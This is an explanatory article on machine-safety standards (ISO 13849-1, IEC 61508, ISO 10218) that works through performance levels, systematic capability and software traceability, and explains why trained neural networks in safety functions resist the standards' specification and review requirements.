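# Why neural networks trained on uncurated data struggle to meet ISO 13849-1's requirements on systematic failure

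## What does ISO 13849-1 require of a machine's safety functions?

ISO 13849-1 is the international standard for the parts of a machine's control system that protect people from injury. It covers machinery from small kitchen appliances and automatic gates to presses and packaging lines, and the safety standard for industrial robots builds on it. The current fourth edition, *Safety of machinery* (2023), requires manufacturers to show by calculation that the protective parts will seldom fail through wear or chance. It also requires records of how those parts were specified, designed and tested, because the calculations cannot reveal a design mistake.

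The records are a problem for neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which no programmer chooses individually. A training program sets them by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

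A foundation model is a very large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A vision-language-action model is a foundation model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers gather much of the data for such models in bulk. Uncurated data are training data that nobody wrote a specification for or reviewed in full.

### How a risk assessment sets the required level

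Pilz, a German maker of safety components, defines a safety function as a machine function whose failure can immediately raise the risk of injury. One example is stopping a saw blade when someone opens the guard door. The hardware and software that carry out the safety function, from the door sensor through the logic to the switch that cuts the motor's power, form the safety-related part of the control system (SRP/CS). ISO 13849-1 applies only to the SRP/CS. The rest of the controller can be ordinary industrial software, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate that this software cannot block or delay the safety function (Lundteigen, 2026, *Machine Safety*).

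Under ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk, designers should first try to remove a hazard through the machine's design, then add safeguards, and use warnings last. Where a safeguard depends on the control system, the designer assigns each safety function a required performance level (PLr), from a (lowest) to e (highest).

Three questions settle it in the handbook by IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers:

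- **Severity.** Would the injury heal, or would it be irreversible or fatal?
- **Exposure.** Does someone reach into the danger zone more than once every fifteen minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the operating time there?
- **Avoidance.** Could the person get out of the way? The assessor has to answer this without counting on the controls. Rollers that normally turn away from the operator's hand may reverse after a fault and draw it in.

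The required performance level ranges from a to c for injuries that heal and from c to e for irreversible ones. Within each range, frequent or long exposure to the hazard raises the level by one step, and so does having little chance of avoiding the harm.

Lundteigen works out the required performance level (PLr) for a circular saw behind a door. The blade can kill, the operator opens the door from time to time to clear out metal shavings, and there is room to step back. She arrives at PLr d. But she first assumes that the door opens about once a day, and an assessor who applied IFA's fifteen-minute rule to that figure would rate exposure as low and arrive at PLr c. ISO acknowledges that any method of estimating risk will show some variance, since the criteria are subjective.

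The level is only one entry in the safety requirements specification. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an account of the new edition by IFA's engineers, the designer must now state for every safety function what triggers it, what reaction must follow and how quickly, which operating modes it applies in, what happens when the power fails, and which function takes priority when two conflict. Someone must then review the specification before design begins. All later work, including testing, refers back to it.

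### How designers find the level they have reached

The achieved level is measured partly by the PFH, the average frequency, per hour, of failures that stop the safety function from working. Lundteigen lists the PFH bands alongside the safety integrity levels (SIL) of a related standard, IEC 62061. The last column converts the bands into years of continuous running.

| Performance level | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | SIL | One dangerous failure in about |
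| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | more than 1,140 years |

(Lundteigen also prints a floor of 10⁻⁸ for level e, the lower edge of SIL 3.)

The first of the estimate's four inputs is the architecture, which the standard sorts into five categories. Category B is a single channel of sensor, logic and output, built to withstand its working conditions. Category 1 is the same channel made from well-tried components, and the 2023 edition does not accept complex components as well-tried. Category 2 adds automatic tests at intervals. In Categories 3 and 4, no single fault may defeat the safety function, which in practice usually means two channels that check each other. Category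 4 must also withstand an accumulation of undetected faults.

The next factor is the reliability of each channel, measured as the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD), which counts as low from 3 years, medium from 10 and high from 30. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the machine's own tests detect. It counts as none below 60%, low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%. Finally, the designer has to guard against common-cause failures, in which a single event such as overheating or contamination disables both channels. IFA describes a points system in which eight typical countermeasures are worth up to 100 points in total, and a design in Category 2, 3 or 4 needs at least 65.

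The saw shows how the pieces fit. Suppose the door opens once a minute for sixteen hours a day, or 350,400 times a year. Component makers publish a figure called B10D, the number of operations after which 10% of a batch has failed dangerously. For a part that operates n times a year, the rule is

MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × n).

Lundteigen's door switch has a B10D of 20 million cycles, which gives a mean time to dangerous failure of 571 years. Her contactor (the heavy relay that cuts the power) has a B10D of 2 million cycles, which gives 57 years. Failure rates add along a channel, so the channel's mean time to dangerous failure is 1 / (1/571 + 1/57), or about 52 years, which counts as high. If tests detect 60% of the switch's dangerous failures and 75% of the contactor's, the average diagnostic coverage, weighted by failure rate, is 73.6%.

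That coverage is low by the ranges in Lundteigen's table, although she calls it medium and accepts a Category 2 design. A Category 2 channel with high reliability and low coverage reaches only level c, one below the level d that the saw requires. The designer would need tests that catch at least 90% of dangerous failures, or a second channel.

How a designer defines the safety function also changes the total failure rate. In one of IFA's examples, opening a guard door stops five drives, but only two of them can hurt a person standing at that door. Counting all five adds five failure rates and may push the total over the limit. IFA recommends including only the two dangerous drives in the function's definition.

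### An industrial robot

Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, publishes a *Safety Functions Table* with twenty numbered entries. The company rates its safety functions at PL d in Category 3, each with a PFH below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, or less than one dangerous failure in about 630 years of continuous running. The emergency stop brings every joint to a standstill and then removes the power. Other functions limit the position and speed of each joint, the force at the tool, the arm's momentum, and the time and distance it needs to stop.

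An engineer can specify each of these as a number with a tolerance, such as 25 newtons for the force limit or 50 milliseconds for the stopping time. The safety functions are also narrowly defined. When the force limit trips, the arm stops and backs off a little, but the ordinary controller does the backing off, and Universal Robots does not count it as part of the safety function.

None of the twenty functions recognises a person. The safeguard stop acts on a signal from an external protective device, and whoever installs the robot has to add that device's PFH to the robot's. The robot's PFH is 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, so the added equipment's must be below roughly 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the total to stay within the band for level d.

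The required level for a robot comes mostly from ISO 10218, the robot safety standard, whose third edition appeared in 2025. The 2011 edition required PL d in Category 3 for all robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new edition sorts robots into two classes. Class I robots have a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 mm per second, and need only PL b or SIL 1. Robots that exceed any of these limits are Class II and need PL d or SIL 2. Manufacturers must also document the PL, SIL, PFH and diagnostic coverage of each safety function. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the standard for robot makers, lists the safety functions in a normative annex, so the list is binding.

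For complete robot installations, Part 2 of ISO 10218 sets default levels of PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop and reduced speed. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a designer may depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment. Both parts of ISO 10218 have been harmonised standards in the European Union since 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them is legally presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover.

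Category 3 is no longer compulsory. At the draft stage, KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) listed three alternatives: PL d in Category 3, SIL 2 with hardware that tolerates one fault, or SIL 2 with a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a committee member from the chipmaker Analog Devices recalls years of debate over this PFH limit, which matches what a single tested channel achieves with an MTTFD of 62 years and 90% diagnostic coverage. He also complains that the old rule focused on the wrong problem, because systematic failures are a bigger worry than random hardware failures in complex technology.

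### The neighbouring standards

ISO 13849-1 overlaps with two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry and grades them by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. IEC 62061 adapts it to machinery and stops at SIL 3. Lundteigen suspects that it omits SIL 4 because operators are so closely involved with machinery that reaching that level would require people to introduce dangerous errors less than about once in a hundred million hours.

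ISO 13849-1 grew out of the European standard EN 954-1 of 1996, which prescribed architectures and contained no probabilities. The second edition added them in 2006. ISO 13849-1 also covers hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical parts, which IEC 61508 leaves out. It is popular with machine builders. IFA reports that 90% of the 715 respondents to a survey ISO and IEC ran in 2012 and 2013 used it. The two organisations tried to merge it with IEC 62061, but ISO's committee gave up in October 2015. A designer can still build a safety function from subsystems developed under either standard.

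### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure comes from wear or chance in a component, such as a contact welding shut or a transistor failing. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate across a large batch is fairly steady, which makes the arithmetic above possible. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the specification, design, manufacture or use of the system, and it recurs whenever the conditions recur. IFA gives wrongly dimensioned parts, logic errors and software faults as examples. Software accounts for a large proportion of systematic failures.

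A failure rate computed from component data is silent about the systematic kind, and the formula makes it plain why. For a part that wears with use, the yearly rate of dangerous failures that escape the tests is

(1 − DC) × 0.1 × n / B10D,

where DC is the diagnostic coverage. The terms describe how well the tests work, how often the part operates and how long such parts last. No term stands for the possibility that the designer misunderstood the hazard.

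Suppose the saw's programmer made the controller ignore the door signal for two seconds after start-up to avoid nuisance stops. The PFH stays the same, because the switch and contactor are as durable as before. But in every saw of that model, the blade now keeps turning if someone opens the door within those two seconds. A second channel running the same program would also ignore the signal, and tests for welded contacts would not detect the defect. How often people get hurt depends on how often operators open the door early, which is not listed in any component data sheet.

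So a PFH in the right band is not enough to claim a performance level. In the design procedure that IFA reproduces from the standard, the designer must also evaluate software and systematic failure, along with category, reliability, diagnostic coverage and common cause failure. The measures for software and systematic failure grow stricter as the required level rises. IEC 61508 has a separate grade, systematic capability, for confidence in the protection against systematic failure. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 now expressly requires a functional safety plan, which sets out the activities, responsibilities and resources for preventing mistakes from specification to later modification. It also gathers the software requirements into a new Clause 7. DGUV notes that, according to the clause's introduction, it contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

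## What is systematic capability, and how does ordinary safety software earn it?

Systematic capability (SC) is a grade for how far engineers can trust the design of a safety component. The term comes from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, which applies it to "elements" such as a sensor, a controller or a piece of software. Grades run from SC 1 to SC 4, each matching the safety integrity level (SIL) of the same number. A safety function that needs SIL 2 normally needs elements with at least SC 2, as well as hardware that seldom fails.

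Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, explains SC to manufacturers and buyers as a measure of confidence that an element meets a given SIL's requirements on systematic failure. The grade covers one specified function, and it holds only if the user follows the element's safety manual. Reeve's example is a temperature transmitter with SC 2 that measures temperatures from 0 to 100 °C to within 2 °C. An engineer who used it at 150 °C, or skipped the maintenance in the manual, could no longer rely on the grade.

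An assessor determines systematic capability by examining how the manufacturer developed the element, because systematic failures have no steady rate to measure. Reeve notes that this examination takes some qualitative judgement.

Good hardware cannot make up for a low SC. A pressure sensor with a failure rate and architecture good enough for SIL 3 can support SIL 2 at most if it has only SC 2. Adding an identical sensor doesn't help, because both contain the same design mistakes. Two SC 2 sensors of different designs can together reach SC 3 if an analysis of common causes shows that they are sufficiently independent. IEC 61508 lets designers raise SC by only one level this way, however many elements they combine.

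### Three routes to the grade

A manufacturer can develop the element to the standard (Route 1S), show that it is proven in use (Route 2S), or have existing software assessed (Route 3S).

Developers of new safety software normally follow Route 1S, which prescribes a lifecycle from specification through design and validation to later modification. Some required techniques, such as reviews and coding rules, prevent mistakes during development. Others limit the harm from mistakes that remain, such as a watchdog timer that triggers a shutdown if the program hangs.

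The standard's tables rate how strongly each technique is recommended at each SIL and how thoroughly the developer must carry it out. In Reeve's extract on validation, functional testing is highly recommended at all four levels, always with high effectiveness. Black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, is recommended, and its required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 to high at SIL 4. Project management is mandatory at every level. Low effectiveness requires defined responsibilities, a schedule and trained staff, and high effectiveness also requires validation by people independent of the designers.

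For software, IEC (2010) puts the choice of techniques in a binding annex and the properties they should achieve in an informative one. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for developers and assessors, reproduces three levels of rigour from the informative annex:

- **R1** has no objective acceptance criteria, or only limited ones. An example is black-box testing that relies on the tester's judgement.
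- **R2** has objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised.
- **R3** uses systematic reasoning to show that the software has the required property, as a formal proof does.

The guide also lists how independent the assessors should be. The table shows what each grade demands on both counts.

| Grade | Matching SIL | Minimum rigour | Who assesses |
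| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SC 1 | SIL 1 | R1 | An independent person |
| SC 2 | SIL 2 | R1 | An independent person or department |
| SC 3 | SIL 3 | R2 where available | An independent department or organisation |
| SC 4 | SIL 4 | Highest available | An independent organisation |

Where the table gives a choice, a complex or novel design calls for the more independent assessor.

Route 2S relies on the software's service record. Under the 61508 Association's guide, the manufacturer needs auditable figures for how many copies are running, a database of reported faults, and evidence that the new use resembles the old one. Bulk sales of untraceable licences don't count, because nobody can tell whether anyone used them. The statistics behind such claims are demanding. The guide describes this route for every SIL, but IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related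 systems* (2016), a technical specification on reused software, supports proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. The specification requires a description of the software that meets the ordinary rules for a requirements specification, and warns that hidden internal states can affect how software runs even when the recorded conditions of use are identical.

Route 3S suits software developed outside the standard that has too few operating hours for Route 2S. The evidence has to come from documents and checks that the original developer may never have produced. The 61508 Association lists a full requirements specification for the new application, a sufficiently precise design specification, and documented reviews and tests of all parts of the code. The manufacturer also has to identify every credible way the software could fail and provide countermeasures. It must remove or disable any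 functions the safety system does not need, or show that they do no harm. All this is hard without the source code.

A manufacturer may combine the routes. An old release with a good service record can qualify under Route 2S, the changes since then under Route 3S, and all future development under Route 1S. But according to the guide, software with no evidence to support an assessment should not be used in a safety system.

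### Where ISO 13849-1 covers the same ground

ISO 13849-1 defines "systematic failure" but not "systematic capability". IBF's *New Standard EN ISO 13849-1:2023*, which maps the previous edition onto the current one, lists all 58 defined terms and every heading, and "systematic capability" appears in neither list.

The standard instead covers the subject in several places. Clause 6.1.7 requires measures against systematic failures. Annex G describes how to control these failures in operation and avoid them during design and integration. Clause 7 contains the software requirements, and Annex N helps developers choose measures to meet them. Clause 10 covers validation, with separate subclauses for software and for the measures against systematic failure. ISO labels both annexes informative, so they offer guidance on meeting the binding clauses.

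ISO 13849-1 makes design quality one of the conditions for achieving a performance level (PL) and does not grade it separately. According to DGUV, validation must include analysis and, whatever the architecture, at least a functional test of each safety function.

A builder who buys a certified component may see ratings from both systems. Reeve's specimen data sheet for a position sensor, for example, lists SC 2 alongside PL c. Under a 2026 draft of the companion standard ISO 13849-2, a builder who integrates a previously validated subsystem need not recheck the safety principles applied inside it. With a safety controller, for instance, the builder validates how the inputs are set up. The manufacturer answers for the controller's internal software, so the machine builder has to defend only a comparatively short program.

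### What Clause 7 requires of software

Clause 7 follows the same division. Embedded software is firmware that a manufacturer supplies inside a device and users cannot modify. Application software is what the machine builder writes for a particular machine, such as the logic that links a guard door to a stop. ISO's comparison of the two editions shows that the 2015 edition already had rules for both in its clause 4.6.

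The requirements also depend on the programming language. In a limited variability language, the programmer mostly connects ready-made blocks. DGUV gives four examples from IEC 61131-3, the standard for programming industrial controllers: ladder diagrams, function block diagrams, sequential function charts and Boolean algebra. A full variability language, such as C or Ada, lets the programmer write almost anything, which makes many more kinds of mistake possible. Embedded software usually needs a full variability language. The 2023 edition adds a decision aid for doubtful cases. A language can count as limited if programming guidelines, compilers or development tools restrict the programmer to a defined program flow.

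Software development under Clause 7 follows the V-model, named after the shape of its diagram. Down the left side, developers turn the safety requirements into a software specification, then a system design, then a design for each module. They write the code at the bottom. Up the right side, they test the modules separately, then together, and then validate the finished software. Each test checks the code against the document at the same level on the left, so module tests use the module designs and validation uses the specification. Each step on the left is followed by a review, because a mistake in the specification would otherwise carry through to the designs and code.

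The new edition has a simplified two-stage version for application software written in a limited variability language, which applies if the programmer uses validated function blocks and verified hardware. Such a program typically just assigns inputs to outputs with simple logic, so the developer can go straight from the specification to the code.

The measures grow stricter with the required level. Annex N sorts software into four cases, for PL a or b, PL c, PL d and PL e, and two tables show which measures are mandatory and which are recommended for each. The developer may follow the measures for the next lower case if the software runs in the test channel of a Category 2 system, or in one of two diverse channels in Category 3 or 4. For example, software in diverse channels for PL d can follow the measures for PL c. This relaxation is based on the assumption that two different programs are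 unlikely to contain the same mistake.

Some software falls under IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard. In the 2015 edition, ISO required embedded software for PL e to follow IEC 61508-3 at the rigour of SIL 3, with relief for two diversely developed channels. The 2026 draft of Part 2 refers readers to both Clause 7 and IEC 61508 for further requirements on embedded software. The 61508 Association takes a stricter view of application programs in general, holding that anyone who writes one in a language such as C must meet the full rigour of IEC 61508 and cannot use sector-specific standards.

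Doug Nix, a machinery safety consultant, would go further and leave all embedded software to IEC 61508-3. In a 2023 talk, he pointed out that ISO excludes the design of individual components from the scope of ISO 13849-1, yet Clause 7.3 sets requirements for their firmware. This was the first reason he gave for recommending that engineers avoid the new edition. The 2015 edition had the same inconsistency, since it also had a subclause on embedded software.

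Builders sometimes want to use an ordinary industrial controller whose manufacturer does not disclose the firmware. Clause 7.3.2 provides an alternative for this case. Nobody can review the firmware, so the builder relies on diversity. For PL c and d, the two channels once had to use different technologies, but DGUV reports that different designs now suffice. The hardware and any existing application software must still meet the standard. (A pretrained neural network is inaccessible in a related way, because its buyer cannot inspect how it came about.)

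Nix doubts that this alternative is sound. He asks whether two standard controllers would now be acceptable even at PL e. DGUV mentions the diversity condition only for PL c and d, which suggests that they would not. He also argues, in an objection that is harder to answer, that the alternative procedure and the ordinary calculation can give failure frequencies for the same circuit that differ by more than a factor of ten, and performance levels that differ by at least one step.

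Clause 7 has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, but ISO accepts that AI "can be used" in safety-related parts. Nix complains that this allows AI without guidance or rules for validation. ISO calls the missing requirements "additional", which implies that the ordinary ones still apply to an AI component and that meeting them would not be enough.

### A worked example: stopping a robot at 2.0 metres

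Suppose a robot works without a fence. A laser scanner measures the distance from the edge of the robot's reach to the nearest person, and a short program must stop the robot when that distance falls below 2.0 m. The names and figures in this example are invented, but the records are the kinds that assessors should look for according to the 61508 Association's guide.

The limit of 2.0 m comes from a calculation. The designer assumes that people walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. A scanner reading may be up to 0.10 s old, the program may take 0.02 s to respond, and the robot may need 0.58 s to brake. That makes 0.70 s, in which a person covers 1.12 m. The designer adds 0.85 m for an outstretched arm and 0.03 m for the scanner's measuring error:

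1.6 × 0.70 + 0.85 + 0.03 = 2.00 m.

The programmer writes the decision in C:

```c
bool stop_required(uint16_t distance_mm, bool valid, uint16_t age_ms)
{
    return (distance_mm < 2000u) || !valid || (age_ms > 100u);
}
```

The function signals a stop if the distance is below 2,000 mm, the scanner has marked the reading as invalid, or the reading is more than 100 ms old. Another part of the controller then stops the robot and prevents a restart until someone presses a reset button. C is a full variability language, so the developer has to follow the full V-model.

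The next table is a traceability table. Each record has a unique name and a link to the records it depends on.

| Record | Content | Linked to | What an assessor learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety function SF-3 | In automatic mode, bring the robot to a standstill within 0.70 s when a person comes closer than 2.0 m. PL d. | Hazard 4 in the risk assessment | Why the function exists, and which assumptions the limit depends on |
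| Software requirements SW-1 to SW-4 | Demand a stop below 2,000 mm (SW-1), on an invalid reading (SW-2) and on a reading older than 100 ms (SW-3). Respond within 20 ms (SW-4). | SF-3 | Whether the designer considered a faulty or silent scanner, and whether each requirement is precise enough to test |
| Design D-1 | One function with three inputs and one output. It runs every 10 ms and keeps no memory of earlier readings. | SW-1 to SW-4 | That the output depends only on the current inputs, so testers need not try different sequences of readings |
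| Code, version 1.1 | The function above | D-1, SW-1 to SW-3 | That every requirement has its condition in the code, and every condition its requirement |
| Review RV-1 | A colleague of the programmer read version 1.0 and found a limit of 200 instead of 2,000. The programmer corrected it in version 1.1. | SW-1, code version 1.0 | That someone other than the programmer read the code, and what mistakes turned up |
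| Tests T-1 to T-4 | Stop at 1,999 mm but not at 2,000 mm. Stop on an invalid reading of 5,000 mm. Stop at an age of 101 ms but not at 100 ms. Longest response 12 ms. | SW-1 to SW-4, code version 1.1 | That the program does what each requirement demands, on both sides of each limit |
| Validation V-1 | A dummy approaches the finished robot at 1.6 m/s thirty times. The robot stands still after 0.66 s at most. | SF-3 | Whether the assumptions about the scanner and the brakes hold for the real machine |
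| Change record CR-7 | A heavier gripper lengthens braking by 0.12 s. The limit rises to 2.2 m. | All records above | Whether the company checks everything that a change affects |

The mistake in the review record is a typical systematic fault. The programmer thought that the scanner reported centimetres, and wrote 200. Since it reports millimetres, every robot running that program would have kept moving until a person was 20 cm away. The reviewer could find the mistake because the requirement gives the limit as 2,000 mm and the code had 200 instead.

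Assessors can follow the links forward from the requirements to look for gaps. If SW-3 had no test, nobody would know whether the robot stops when the scanner's cable breaks. Assessors can also work backward from the code to look for behaviour that nobody asked for. The faulty saw controller described earlier ignored its door signal for two seconds after start-up. That condition would have stood out in a traceability table because no safety requirement called for it.

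Assessors themselves check only a sample of the links. The 61508 Association recommends a representative sample that concentrates on difficult areas such as timing, interfaces, complex logic and changed requirements. It also tells them to be suspicious if the developers rewrote a requirement many times or had trouble agreeing on it.

A handful of tests is enough here only because people can read the code. The two numerical inputs can each take 65,536 values, and with the valid or invalid flag that makes about 8.6 billion combinations. The assessor can see from the code that the result can change only at 2,000 mm, at 100 ms, or when the flag changes. The assessor can therefore use tests on both sides of those points to draw conclusions about the distances in between. A tester who saw only inputs and outputs could not rule out a failure at, say, 1,217 mm.

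The tests also depend on the compiler, the tool that translates the code into instructions for the processor. IEC 61508 puts compilers in its most demanding class of tools, T3, because their output becomes part of the safety system. The developer has to assess how the compiler could fail and show that it works as documented. To speed up a program, a compiler can rearrange code or remove code that appears to do nothing, which could include a protective check. The guide therefore counts any change to the settings for these optimisations as a significant modification to the software.

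The change record shows how the links are used once the robot is in service. With the heavier gripper, the total time rises to 0.82 s and the calculated distance is 2.19 m, which the designer rounds up to 2.2 m. Before anyone edits the code, the company has to analyse the effects of the change. The links lead from the braking time to the safety function, SW-1, one number in the code and two sets of tests. The requirements for invalid and old readings stay the same, though a careful developer would also repeat the tests for those requirements. The company also has to keep the old version so that it can rebuild exactly what is running on robots already sold.

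If the builder made the distance adjustable, clause 6.3 of the standard would also apply. It covers settings that authorised people enter with a software tool, and it requires checks on the tool and documentation of the settings. DGUV notes that the clause does not cover automated parameterisation, in which software chooses the values.

A machine can be dangerous even when its table is complete. The calculation assumes that people walk. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 2.1 m in 0.70 s, and the limit would have to be almost 3 m. The records would still be consistent, and all the tests would pass. Someone would notice the problem only if they questioned the assumption while reviewing the specification or during validation.

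### Does careful development lead to fewer failures?

Critics of IEC 61508 have long objected that little evidence links these development practices to particular failure rates. SIL 2 permits only a tenth as many dangerous failures as SIL 1, yet the minimum rigour for software at both levels is R1, which may mean no objective acceptance criteria. The tables strengthen some of the recommendations for techniques from SIL 1 to SIL 2, but they rate effectiveness only as low, medium or high and do not estimate how many failures a technique prevents.

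Such estimates would be hard to obtain. At the upper limit for SIL 2, one dangerous failure per million hours, a fleet of 1,000 machines that each run for 4,000 hours a year would have about four dangerous failures a year. To find out whether stricter development helped, researchers would need several such fleets doing similar work with software developed in different ways. They would also need reliable fault reports, and the 61508 Association warns that reported faults may understate the true rate. A technician who clears a software fault by restarting the controller may never learn that the software was at fault.

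Nix criticises one of the new edition's methods on similar grounds. Electromagnetic interference can cause systematic failures, and a builder may demonstrate protection against it by collecting points for measures such as shielding and filters. DGUV explains that each measure is worth between 10 and 30 points, and that a two-channel system needs 280 points and a single-channel system 230. Nix objects that DGUV developed the scoring method, which ISO adopted, without any peer-reviewed publication or available trial data. Some of the measures are surely sensible, but nobody outside DGUV can check why the threshold for a two-channel system is 280 points rather than 270.

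Defenders of the standard can reply that SC by definition expresses confidence rather than a measured failure rate, and that engineers have good reasons for that confidence even without statistics. Each practice targets a known kind of mistake. A review can catch a wrong unit, a traceability table can reveal a missing test, and change control keeps an outdated limit from staying in the program after the gripper is replaced. Correcting one mistake protects every machine that runs the program. Waiting for statistical proof would also mean selling machines for years with less protection against mistakes that engineers already know how to find.

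The reply is a good case for the practices but a weaker one for the numbers. It gives reason to think the review made the robot safer, but it does not establish that software with SC 2 has a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours. The reply also depends on people being able to understand the software they are checking. In the robot example, a colleague could see that a number in the code differed from the number in the requirement.

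## Which of these requirements fail when the program is a trained network?

A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam, so the robot with the 2.0 m limit also stops for a pallet or a parked trolley. A factory that often moves pallets past the robot may want it to stop only for people, and could replace the scanner with a camera and a neural network that detects people. The safety function and its required level, PL d, stay the same.

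### The stop function with a camera

The figures in this example are again invented. The network takes a greyscale picture of 640 × 480 pixels and returns a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that a person is probably closer than 2.0 m. A short program turns the score into a decision:

```c
bool stop_required(float score, bool valid, uint16_t age_ms)
{
    return (score >= 0.1f) || !valid || (age_ms > 100u);
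}
```

The score comes from a longer calculation in layers, and each layer runs code like this:

```c
for (int j = 0; j < n_out; j++) {
    float sum = bias[j];
    for (int i = 0; i < n_in; i++)
        sum += weight[j][i] * in[i];
    out[j] = sum > 0.0f ? sum : 0.0f;
}
```

The code multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and replaces negative sums with zero. The next layer takes these results as its inputs, and the last layer converts its sum to a number between 0 and 1. None of this code is specific to people or distances, so the same code could sort apples with a different file of weights.

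Suppose the network has 3 million parameters, which engineers write together as θ. The developers collect N = 100,000 pictures. They label picture xᵢ with yᵢ = 1 if it shows a person closer than 2.0 m, and with yᵢ = 0 if it doesn't. The training program then looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss:

θ* = arg min (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

Here f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's score for the picture, and the loss ℓ measures how far the score is from the label. A common choice is −ln(score) for pictures labelled 1 and −ln(1 − score) for pictures labelled 0. If a person is too close, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

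The program starts from random parameters and improves them in many small steps. In each step, parameter θⱼ changes by

−η × (1/N) Σ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θⱼ,

where η sets the size of the step, and each derivative tells the program how the loss on one picture would respond to a small change in θⱼ. (In practice, programs use a small batch of pictures for each step.) The sum pools standing people, crouching people and empty floors. Nothing in the procedure assigns a parameter to crouching people or to the limit of 2.0 m.

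The traceability table for the new software therefore has gaps:

| Requirement | Code | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SW-1: stop when a person is closer than 2.0 m | `score >= 0.1f` | No link |
| SW-2: stop on an invalid picture | `!valid` | None needed |
| SW-3: stop on a picture older than 100 ms | `age_ms > 100u` | None needed |
| SW-4: respond within 20 ms | The whole program | None needed |
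| No link | The layer calculation | Numbers 1 to 3,000,000 |

An assessor can trace SW-1 forward only as far as a comparison with 0.1. Tracing backward also fails, because 3 million numbers affect the robot's behaviour and none of them has its own requirement. The figure of 2.0 m was in the instructions to the people who labelled the pictures, but it does not appear in the program.

Averaging the loss over all pictures also hides rare cases. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 pictures show a person in a wheelchair, and the network gives all of them a score of 0.01. This adds only 0.0023 to the average loss. If the network classifies every other picture correctly, it is 99.95% accurate but never stops the machine for a person in a wheelchair. The developers can give these pictures more weight, but only if they have anticipated the case.

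Training can also go wrong when the training program has no bugs. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, distinguishes three sources of error. The best function that the network's structure allows may still differ from the intended one, the training data are only a sample, and the search for parameters may settle on a poor solution.

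### What each measure still achieves

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, separates the code from the parameters. The Bureau of Indian Standards republished it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report compares the code to a software library or a compiler, which developers can handle under existing safety standards. Parameters that engineers choose by hand can also follow the usual lifecycle, because an assessor can examine the knowledge behind them. But a neural network's parameters are often too complex to understand, analyse or verify.

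Five common measures give different results for the two parts:

| Measure | Code that runs the network | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Holds | Fails |
| Modular design | Holds | Holds in form only |
| Code review | Holds | Fails |
| Structural test coverage | Holds | Holds in form only |
| Impact analysis | Holds | Holds in form only |

"In form only" means that a developer can complete the step and file the document without learning much about the network's behaviour. This may be easy to do under ISO 13849-1. IFA (2020) called the previous edition's requirements for embedded software "very general and concise". But IFA's *Safety-related application software for machinery* (2016) says the software rules are meant to prevent dangerous systematic errors, and a document that could not have revealed such an error doesn't serve that purpose.

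The specification fails at SW-1. According to clause 9.2 of TR 5469, the choice of training data and loss function replaces the specification, so nobody can trace individual behaviours to individual statements. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that the data are an inadequate substitute because a specification can cover infinitely many cases. The rule "Stop below 2,000 mm" determines the correct answer for every distance the scanner can report, while 100,000 labelled pictures determine it only for those pictures. The number of possible pictures at this resolution has about 740,000 digits, and although most of these pictures are meaningless noise, nobody can list the ones that aren't.

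Developers can still specify a good deal. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) concludes that a specification now has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. In one example in TR 5469, two people label every picture independently and a third relabels a random 10%, and an assessor can check whether they did. But TR 5469 also warns that a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

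Requirements for the network's output can be measurable too. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) has an example in which the network draws a box around each pedestrian. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. This makes testing more objective, but someone still has to decide what counts as a pedestrian in each test picture.

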